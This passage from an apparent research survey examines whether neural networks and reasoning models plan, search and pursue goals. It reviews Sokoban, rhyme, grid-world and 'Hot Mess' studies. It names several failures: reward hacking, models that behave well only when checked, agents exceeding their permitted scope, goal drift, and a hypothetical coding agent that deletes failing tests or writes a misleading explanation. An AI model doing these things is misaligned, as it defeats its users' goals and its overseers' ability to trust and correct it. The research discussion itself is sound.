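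One level shows the network backtracking. A path growing backwards from the target reached a square where it could go straight or turn. It went straight, turned at a wall and hit a second wall. Negative activations then spread back along the path and weakened it at the original square, so the turn became the stronger option. The new path met the one growing from the box, which solved the level. When the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive, the path stayed and the network planned a route through the wall. They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, wherever a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative activation. It prevented the weakening 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in those for near moves. Negative activations also have other uses in the channels for near moves, which may explain the lower figure.

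The network evaluates paths crudely. In another level, the researchers started it with two partial paths from a box to a target, each two squares short of the target. The completed paths would be 13 and 7 squares long, and the network chose the longer one. When the long path had three squares to go and the short one had two, it chose the short one. So the network does not compare lengths. It usually picks short paths because all paths grow at about the same speed and the short ones tend to connect first.

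This process fits the definition of search used here, because the network keeps competing paths, strengthens or weakens each one depending on what lies along it, and acts on the one that remains. The 2024 study's probes found no estimate of how good each plan was, so the study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The later work suggests that no separate estimate exists, because the same numbers store a path and determine whether the network keeps it.

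Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same structure in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights. But their account doesn't explain what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason. They also present the network as the first clear example of a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

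### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have looked for plans in language models using tasks where the end of a sentence constrains its beginning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They approximated the network with features, which are units that often stand for a single recognisable concept. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

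When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model moved towards "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. The model often rewrote the whole line to fit the word. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan.

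Hanna and Ameisen turn this result into a definition with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", but this is backward planning only if the representation also helps produce "is".

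Researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a", and only the largest did so reliably. Suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features helped the models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The features act through intermediate steps, since their effect on "an" was much weaker when the researchers held the rest of the network's features fixed. This meets the researchers' definition of planning, but the model plans only one word ahead.

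In couplets, the Qwen3 models planned much less than Claude had. Steering at the end of the first line could make the larger models rhyme with a different sound about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make the new sound any easier to reach. The models mostly began the second line without preparing for its end, then retrieved the sound they needed from the first line as the end approached.

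### A readable rhyme that the model does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) directly compared the plans that probes can decode with the plans that models use, in models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui then took a first line ending in "fright" and replaced the activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the model relied on that position, its second line should rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the activations in every layer.

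| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. The others used the rhyme word itself while writing, although the rhyme could also be read from the activations at the line break in the large Qwen and Llama models. In the largest Gemma model, five attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) carried most of the rhyme information to the line break. The tests used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between this model and the others is large enough that the imprecision has little effect on the comparison.

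Even the Gemma result is weaker evidence of planning than Anthropic's. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound, so the model may have carried the sound forward without choosing a word.

Where researchers intervene also matters. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But according to Ma and Rui, most of these models kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is much like changing that word in the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to this change, so the intervention doesn't show that the model planned ahead.

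### Search in a looped model

Couplets can show whether a model prepares an ending, but not whether it compares several. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* examines such comparison more closely in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Huginn's developers varied the number of passes during training, so it can give an answer after any pass. The researchers ran 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of every option after each pass.

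Huginn was asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. It first spread its probability almost evenly across the options, then gave the most to "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Reversals like this, described earlier, occurred in 32% of cases. An option counted as abandoned only if it had led for at least three passes in a row. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. In 22% it was the next closest, and in 6% the least close.

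These shares add up to 100%, so either Huginn never switched away from a correct answer and the reversals could only have helped, or the count omits such cases and we can't tell how often a reversal did harm. The paper relies on the 34% higher accuracy in cases with a reversal. If that is a relative difference, accuracy would be about 39% without a reversal, compared with 52% with one. But this is only a correlation, and Huginn may reverse more often on questions it can answer but that have one plausible wrong option. A fairer comparison would stop Huginn just before each reversal and score the answer it had at that point.

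The researchers also varied the options while keeping the question the same, and the results are better evidence that the process responds to the problem. The probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end.

But an even spread at the start doesn't necessarily mean that the model is exploring, since a model that had not yet worked anything out would show the same spread. The question also listed the candidates, so Huginn didn't have to generate them. It may be gathering evidence for all four answers at once, which is simpler than following a path, finding it blocked and trying another.

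### A reasoning model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, writing a reasoning trace before each move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes.

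Every move was optimal on open floor, but only about 67% of moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on familiar layouts. When a locked door added a subgoal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another layout, two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model collected that key 67% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This association may compete with the goal in the prompt, although it rarely stopped the model from reaching the goal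 when the door was gone.

The researchers then probed the activations just before the model began its trace. A small neural network correctly classified about 70% of squares as wall, open floor, player or goal. On grids where this probe reached 76%, a simpler linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps placed the player and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but showed the walls poorly. The accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% before the trace to 60% after it.

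If the model acts on a blurred map of the grid, some of its mistakes should be optimal on that map. Arghal and colleagues found that about 58% of its non-optimal moves were optimal on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the decoded map explained the model's moves less well than the real grid did. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real grid. The probe probably lost detail that the model still had, so a move that looks sensible on the decoded map may have had another cause.

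They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves. With activations from before the trace, it got the next move right 41.5% of the time, and with activations from after the trace, 66.5%. Guessing among four directions would give 25%. For runs of five moves or more, it did better with the activations from before the trace, but even then it got the first five all right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but a decoder given only the fact that the goal was down and to the right could choose between those two directions and get all five right about 3% of the time. Part of what looks like a plan may therefore be information about the goal's general direction.

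The rise from 41.5% to 66.5% is the more useful result for understanding what a trace does. It suggests that the model often had not chosen its next move before writing, though a better decoder might have detected the move earlier.

It is still unclear whether the model uses the decoded map. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the player or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when done in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model might store the map in several places, or it might go back to the text of the grid when needed, as most of the rhyming models went back to the rhyme word.

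### What carries over to reasoning models

The Sokoban network and reasoning models both learn from rewards for outcomes. The Sokoban network learned a working search from such rewards, without demonstrations or text to imitate, which counts against the idea that models can only learn the appearance of search. The result doesn't show that a reasoning model has learned to search, because the Sokoban network's design made the task much easier. Its channels line up with the squares of the level and its weights connect neighbouring squares, so the network can extend a path one square at a time. A language model has to build any such map itself, and the one that Arghal and colleagues decoded was blurred.

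The Sokoban network can overwrite its earlier activations to erase a bad path, and Huginn can revise its activations on every loop. An ordinary transformer cannot change the activations of earlier tokens, so to drop a plan it has to compute something at a later token that overrides it. It also uses different weights in each layer, so it can't apply the same rule for extending a plan repeatedly within a single forward pass unless training has built a similar rule into many layers. Writing a trace allows some of this repetition, because the model runs the same layers again for each new token. A long search in such a model therefore probably depends at least partly on the text.

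Training on outcomes might also make language models plan more than the rhyming studies suggest. In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on it to plan, but they did not test the idea.

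A direct test would be to change a plan inside a reasoning model partway through its trace, then check whether both the later text and the answer follow the new plan. Taufeeque and colleagues could do the equivalent in Sokoban because they knew which activations represented "push the box right from here". Steering a reasoning model's confidence can make it stop or continue, but doesn't select one plan over another. To select a plan, researchers would first have to find where the model represents its options.

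## How consistently reasoning models pursue a goal within a task

Researchers can look for signs of search in a model's behaviour without finding where it represents its options. A system that chooses its steps to reach one outcome should use whatever abilities help, and its repeated attempts should tend to end in the same place. If longer reasoning meant better search, it should strengthen both tendencies. The main study of repeated attempts found that errors became less consistent as traces got longer, but researchers disagree about what that means.

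### Using an ability when a larger task needs it

A model can fail at a task because it lacks an ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure only the second kind of failure. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

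GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best result expected given the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. A weak model can still score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

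To estimate R*, the researchers test each ability separately. In the tower task, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and can measure any of them any number of times. The measurements have a random error of about 10%, and the researchers tell the model that repeating them helps. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. A simulation then applies the errors from that test to the blocks in the tower task and stacks the two that appear tallest.

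In another task, the model receives the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces about one in five of its actions with a random one and sometimes inserts irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the larger task's length did not explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements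 of each, and then built a poor tower without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, though the block could be at most 10 cm tall.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what it could have achieved. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

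A system that chose its steps by their outcomes would keep measuring as long as a better estimate was likely to improve the tower. Most of these models stopped sooner, but they may have been balancing the stated goal against others their developers had trained into them, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore can't show whether training a model to reason makes it more goal-directed.

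### Splitting errors into bias and variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), a study from a research fellowship at Anthropic, tested reasoning models. It builds on a blog post by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who observed that fears of misaligned AI usually assume a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. He suggested that a very capable system might instead be a "hot mess", as people often are, and act in ways that serve no consistent goal.

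To find out which kind of failure is more common, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

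In the simplest example, which uses squared error, each answer to a four-option question is written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Option A, the correct answer, is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that always picks B has the average answer (0, 1, 0, 0), so its bias² is 1² + 1² = 2. Its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.

A model that picks B and C equally often has the average answer (0, ½, ½, 0). Its bias² is 1² + ½² + ½² = 1.5. Each answer differs from the average by ½ in two places, so the variance is ½² + ½² = 0.5. Its error-incoherence is 0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, although it is wrong every time, just like the model that always picks B.

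| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C equally often | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The last model always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, yet it has the highest error-incoherence in the table. If a model always answers a question with either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A high value can therefore mean either that the model's errors vary or that it makes one particular error only some of the time.

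For their main results, Hägele and colleagues replaced squared error with a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Bogdan and colleagues used to score the importance of sentences. The two versions gave different values but the same general patterns.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. They also included SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempted fix passed. In the main multiple-choice results, the Claude and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option, so they could express doubt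 instead of guessing.

When the researchers sorted questions by the average length of a model's traces, error-incoherence rose with length in every case. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions. The pattern for Qwen3 was nearly identical at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

The team also asked the safety questions without answer options. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found that the embeddings varied more when the models reasoned for longer. Some of that variation could come from wording, since two refusals in different words have different embeddings.

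A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, thought the finding was trivial. Longer traces tend to go with harder questions, and the commenter reasoned that harder questions lead to more mistakes, so variance should account for more of the error. But more mistakes don't necessarily increase variance's share of the error. A hard question may have one very plausible wrong option that a model picks every time, in which case its error-incoherence is 0.

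Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question at the median trace length. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. There may be short, plausible arguments for only one or two of a question's options, but long ones for several. Longer traces would then end in more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. This explanation fits the data, but it would still be evidence about search, because if a model can argue itself into more of the options the longer it writes, its evaluations are too weak to rule out the bad ones.

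### Naturally long traces and larger budgets

Indecision can also cause a long trace rather than result from one. In the steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues, lowering a model's confidence made it write more. A model that happens to waver on one attempt will probably write a longer trace and is also more likely to end on an unusual answer.

Researchers can help separate cause from effect by varying the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer or encourages it to. On GPQA, larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. The difference between naturally long and naturally short traces was much larger and went the other way, with more error-incoherence in the long traces.

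These results are compatible. Students who spend longest on an exam question are often the least sure of the answer, yet giving the whole class more time usually helps. So the study doesn't show that letting a model think longer makes it less consistent. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help through better backtracking and error correction, but this is a guess because the companies don't publish how their budgets work.

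Combining several answers also made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that alternates between B and C, averaging answers in groups of four would reduce the variance from 0.5 to 0.125 and the error-incoherence from 0.25 to about 0.08. The averaged answer would still be wrong, and the model would not have changed. This is one reason not to treat error-incoherence as a measure of how strongly a model pursues a goal.

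### Larger models

The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

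f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. At test time each model continued from its own previous step, so its errors could build up. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so more of the remaining error was scatter. The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

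LessWrong user RobertM disputes this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argues that a bias due to lack of ability is different from a tendency to pursue the wrong thing. An archer whose arrows always land to the left has a bias but isn't aiming left. The objection seems right for this experiment because the training data contained only one objective, so the models had no other goal to learn. The bias that the larger models lost as they improved was probably due to a lack of skill.

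### Whether varied errors mean weak optimization

Hägele and colleagues infer that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. In their blog post about the study, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

However, a search for a single goal can fail in different ways. In the 4-6-8 puzzle, a model that starts with 4 + 6 = 10 and then runs out of space might end on 18 in one attempt, 2 in another and 80 in a third, even though it was trying to reach 24 every time. Lu and colleagues described wandering exploration, in which a model forgets some options and repeats others, and this would produce similarly varied errors. Longer tasks give the search more chances to go wrong, so error-incoherence could rise with length while the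 goal stayed the same.

A model can also make consistent errors without pursuing a goal. If it recalls a fact incorrectly, it may pick the same wrong option every time. RobertM points out that a broken model would have an error-incoherence of 0 if it always gave the same answer, and Sohl-Dickstein accepts this.

A model that picks the wrong option in a chemistry question has also presumably tried to pick the right one, so its error isn't evidence that it chose a different goal. The study measures how models fail at a goal that their developers trained them to achieve, so it can't show how consistently a model would pursue a different goal if it had one.

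The measure also compares separate attempts rather than checking consistency within one. A model playing four-in-a-row might build a line on the left in one game and on the right in the next, even though all its moves within each game follow a single plan. In a reply to RobertM, one author acknowledged that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript were correlated. Consistency within a transcript matters more for judging whether a trace carries out a search.

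Another commenter objected that the best strategy is sometimes random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any fixed pattern, so a good player varies their moves, and the measure could count this as incoherence. The objection doesn't affect GPQA or MMLU, where each question has one right answer, but it does limit how far the measure could extend to games, negotiation or creative work.

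The best argument for the paper's inference came from a commenter. A model that is very good at achieving goals in general but has learned the wrong objective would usually find the best way to achieve that objective. It would then rarely vary its approach, so its failures should be consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a model is not of this kind. The commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

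### The exchange between critics and authors

RobertM also objects that the measure doesn't account for how often a model fails. A model with tiny bias and variance could have an error-incoherence close to 1 if its bias were the smaller of the two, and he sees no reason to find that reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would still be safer than one with more bias than variance, because its bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time.

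They disagree most about deceptive models, which hide a goal and behave well when someone is checking. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the framework covers these models because they would consistently reach an outcome their developers did not want, which would count as bias. The last row of the table above is a counterexample. If B were a harmful action, a model that chose it one time in ten would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though every failure served the same goal. A model that always chose B in certain situations would be measured as biased, but only if the test included those situations. RobertM expects a deceptive model to look friendly while people are measuring it.

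They also disagree about whether we should expect models to become optimizers. Hägele and colleagues argue that a system that generates text or actions step by step can behave in a vast number of ways, and that almost none of these amount to optimizing a fixed objective. RobertM objects that almost none of them amount to writing grammatical English either, yet models do that very well because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says the point is only that any such property takes work to achieve. He adds that companies train models to make fewer errors overall, without trying to influence whether the remaining errors come from bias or variance.

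Sohl-Dickstein and his coauthors revised some of their claims. He apologised for parts of the blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence", while the current version uses "error-incoherence". One author suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they studied. The revised post calls the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent.

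Sohl-Dickstein still defends the paper and calls the link between task length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". The correlation appeared in every setting tested, which supports him, but it is much weaker evidence for predictions about future systems. The models date from 2025, and developers have since worked hard on training models to complete longer tasks, which could change how they fail.

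Hägele and colleagues also conclude that reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, deserves relatively more attention. A model that does this is pursuing the goal its training rewarded, so its behaviour may be quite consistent. They believe their own tasks' scoring had no serious flaws of this kind, so their results are little evidence of how common reward hacking is. In incidents in 2026, agents pursuing a test's score went beyond the scope they had permission to work in, a kind of failure that multiple-choice questions can't reveal.

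### Changing the objective

A more direct test of whether a model is pursuing a goal is to change the goal and see whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this inside a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. It isn't a reasoning model, but the experiment shows what such a test can look like. Each of their 253 prompts listed two to four subtasks for one program, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome.

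The researchers found 122 attention heads whose combined output carries information about the next subtask. When they injected this output into a separate run of the same model and asked what operation was under way, the model could often describe the subtask. Three tokens before the code for a subtask began, the description matched what the model wrote next in more than 90% of cases.

They also copied the output from a Python program into the start of a C++ program. The model then carried out the same subtask in C++, with different code, up to 96% of the time. Another model judged the matches and accepted partial ones, so these figures are somewhat high. Even so, the copied signal seems to specify the subtask but not how to code it.

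The signal also lasted while the model wrote the code for a subtask. A transformer can't simply pass the signal from token to token, because each pass uses up one of its limited number of layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has already written. To test this, they changed what the attention heads read from the task description halfway through a subtask, and the model switched to a different subtask.

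The model's actions therefore depend on a goal that researchers can swap. But the prompt had already divided the work into steps, so the model did not have to search for a way to reach the goal. According to the paper, models of this size also don't reliably keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way.

If models keep rereading their goal, the text that builds up after it might lead them away from that goal. In a *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted further in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure, though some held to the goal much better than others. They also found evidence that agents become more prone to repeat patterns in their context as it gets longer. The useless key in the grid world of Arghal and colleagues had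 a similar pull, though it only looked like part of a goal.

More recent agents are harder to distract. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits, and they mostly kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift. This is what we would expect if a model infers what it should be doing partly from what seems to have happened so far. If so, an agent's ability to keep to a goal may depend on not having drifted from it earlier.

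Losing track of the goal might also explain some of the error-incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, predicts that it explains most of the incoherence. The other causes the post lists are failing to look for available information and having the wrong values. As a test, it proposes restating the relevant goal or safety information just before the decision where a model went wrong. If the model then chose correctly, it had the right values but had lost track of the information. The post doesn't report any results from this test.

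None of these studies changed a reasoning model's objective and then checked both its trace and its actions. Checking only the trace could mislead, because a model might write about the new objective but keep acting on the old one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did something similar when it wrote that it should take more measurements and then started building.

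## What each reading implies about consequentialist optimization

Whether a reasoning model optimizes for outcomes within a task depends partly on what counts as optimizing. Alignment researchers use one definition based on how a system works internally and a looser one based on what it achieves, and a model can meet one but not the other.

### Optimizers and consequentialist models

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search.

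Training searches for weights that score well, and the resulting network may be only a large set of useful heuristics. But training can also produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues applied this term to their Sokoban network. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. In one example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When the doors are blue, it may still go to them, or it may go to red objects that aren't doors.

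Under the looser, behavioural definition, a model is consequentialist if it reliably brings about some outcome despite obstacles, whatever happens inside it. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contained a network that could propose moves without search. Even when it plays alone, this network steers a wide range of positions towards a win. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes no assumptions about internal structure when it defines systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

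In *Selection vs Control*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski says that the definition from Hubinger and colleagues covers only selection, in which a system compares options before choosing one. It leaves out control, in which a system has one attempt at the problem and adjusts as it goes. For example, a thermostat never compares plans, but it keeps a room warm when someone opens a window.

Applying the stricter definition to reasoning models is awkward because their goal usually comes from the prompt. An objective such as "make these tests pass" may be found only in the text the network reads and writes, not in the network itself. It makes sense to count that text as part of the system, since a transformer probably can't run a long search without it. Even so, the objective that matters is the standard the model uses to evaluate its options, which may differ from the goal in the prompt.

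### Direct and amortised optimization

A related distinction concerns when the work of optimizing takes place. A direct optimizer does it when it meets a problem x, by looking for the answer a with the highest score U:

a* = argmax_a U(a, x)

An amortised optimizer does most of the work in advance. Training adjusts the weights φ of a function f so that its outputs are close to known good answers, with L measuring the distance:

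φ* = argmin_φ average of L(a*, f_φ(x)) over the training problems

After training, an amortised optimizer answers a new problem by computing f_φ*(x). In the 4-6-8 puzzle, a direct optimizer might work through the 48 paths until one gives 24. An amortised optimizer that has trained on many such puzzles might write (8 − 4) × 6 straight away.

With more time, a direct optimizer can examine more options, and it can find an answer unlike any it has encountered before because it only needs to score the options. An amortised optimizer is quick, but its results depend on how well its training generalizes to the new problem. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, a learned network proposes promising moves and a tree search compares them. People also seem to act mostly from habit on familiar tasks, and to plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

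A reasoning model computes every token with the same learned function, so the optimization behind each token is amortised, but the tokens together may or may not amount to a direct search. Training can also amortise a direct search. For example, sampling 100 answers and keeping the one with the best score is direct optimization, and training the model to write such answers on its first attempt amortises it. This may be part of what happened in the models that Kang, Deng and colleagues studied, where reinforcement learning improved first answers much more than later corrections.

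Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should produce a network that searches. Suppose there are N kinds of problem, each needing a different strategy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the strategies that remain. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of its own searching on any problem, and the rest of P is spread over the N kinds. Training should then favour the x that maximizes

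(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², then with 10 kinds of problem the best x is 5. Training supplies another 997.5 bits for each kind, so the network does almost no searching of its own. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 and training supplies 75 bits for each. With 200, the best x is 100 and training supplies nothing beyond the ability to search. Varied tasks therefore favour search, as does a place to store intermediate results, which a trace provides. A penalty on running time counts against search. Hubinger and colleagues also say that precomputed habits make sense when developers spend far more on training a model than on running it. Reasoning models use more computation when they run, which weakens that case for habits.

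### A coding agent under each reading

Suppose a library's late-fee program fails 2 of its 40 automatic tests, and a user tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The agent, which can edit files and run commands, could repair the function that counts the days, add a special rule for the two dates in the failing tests, or delete those tests. Each option would leave no failing tests, but only the repair would make the fees correct.

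| What the agent does | Where the objective lies | Effect of more thinking time | Unforeseen solutions | What the trace reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep search in the trace | In the prompt and the written evaluations | Stronger optimization while the evaluations hold up | Yes, including plans with many steps | The options and the reasons for the choice |
| Shallow search in the trace | In learned judgements of how good a step looks | Gains that shrink | Mostly single steps | The options, plus lookahead with little influence |
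| Search in activations | In the weights and activations | Some gain from extra computation | As far as the internal search reaches | Little, and it may mislead |
| Learned style | Only in the reward used in training | Little extra optimization | New combinations of familiar fixes | What such traces usually look like |

An agent that searches deeply works out the consequences of its edits before making them. It might write that a new way of counting days would fix both failing tests but break a third, that a change to the calendar code would fix the third, and that this pair of edits is better than its other plans. If its only standard is that no test fails, deleting the two failing tests scores as well as the repair and takes less work. With more time, the agent can compare more plans, so it is more likely to find solutions that neither the user nor the developers expected. Hubinger and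 colleagues worry that this kind of optimization can lead to extreme actions outside the intended task. But this agent is the easiest to monitor, because its reasoning passes through the text. Someone reading the trace could see the plan to delete the tests before the agent acted on it.

A shallow searcher lists several edits and picks the one that looks best, much as most of the models in the four-in-a-row study seemed to pick moves. Its objective is whatever makes an edit look promising to it, which is only a proxy for the user's goal. Listing more edits helps less and less. If the quality of edits follows a bell curve and the agent judges them perfectly, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The agent could still surprise the user, since deleting a test takes a single step. It would probably miss a plan that starts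 by breaking working code to reorganize it. Someone reading its trace might also put too much weight on a long plan, reassuring or alarming, that had no effect on what the agent did.

However, a coding agent can make an edit, run the tests to see which still fail, and choose again, so it doesn't have to predict the results of each edit. This is closer to control than to selection, and it can lead the agent to an outcome 50 steps away as long as each step brings visible progress. Shallow lookahead in a board game is therefore weak evidence that an agent with tools can't pursue distant outcomes.

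If the search happens in activations, the objective may be hard to find. The Sokoban network has no separate score for each path, so it is debatable whether it represents an objective explicitly. Our coding agent might choose the special rule for two dates before it writes anything, then write a plausible explanation of how calendars work. More tokens could help the agent even if their content didn't matter, as dots helped DeepSeek V3, but the network's depth would still limit the number of sequential steps in each pass.

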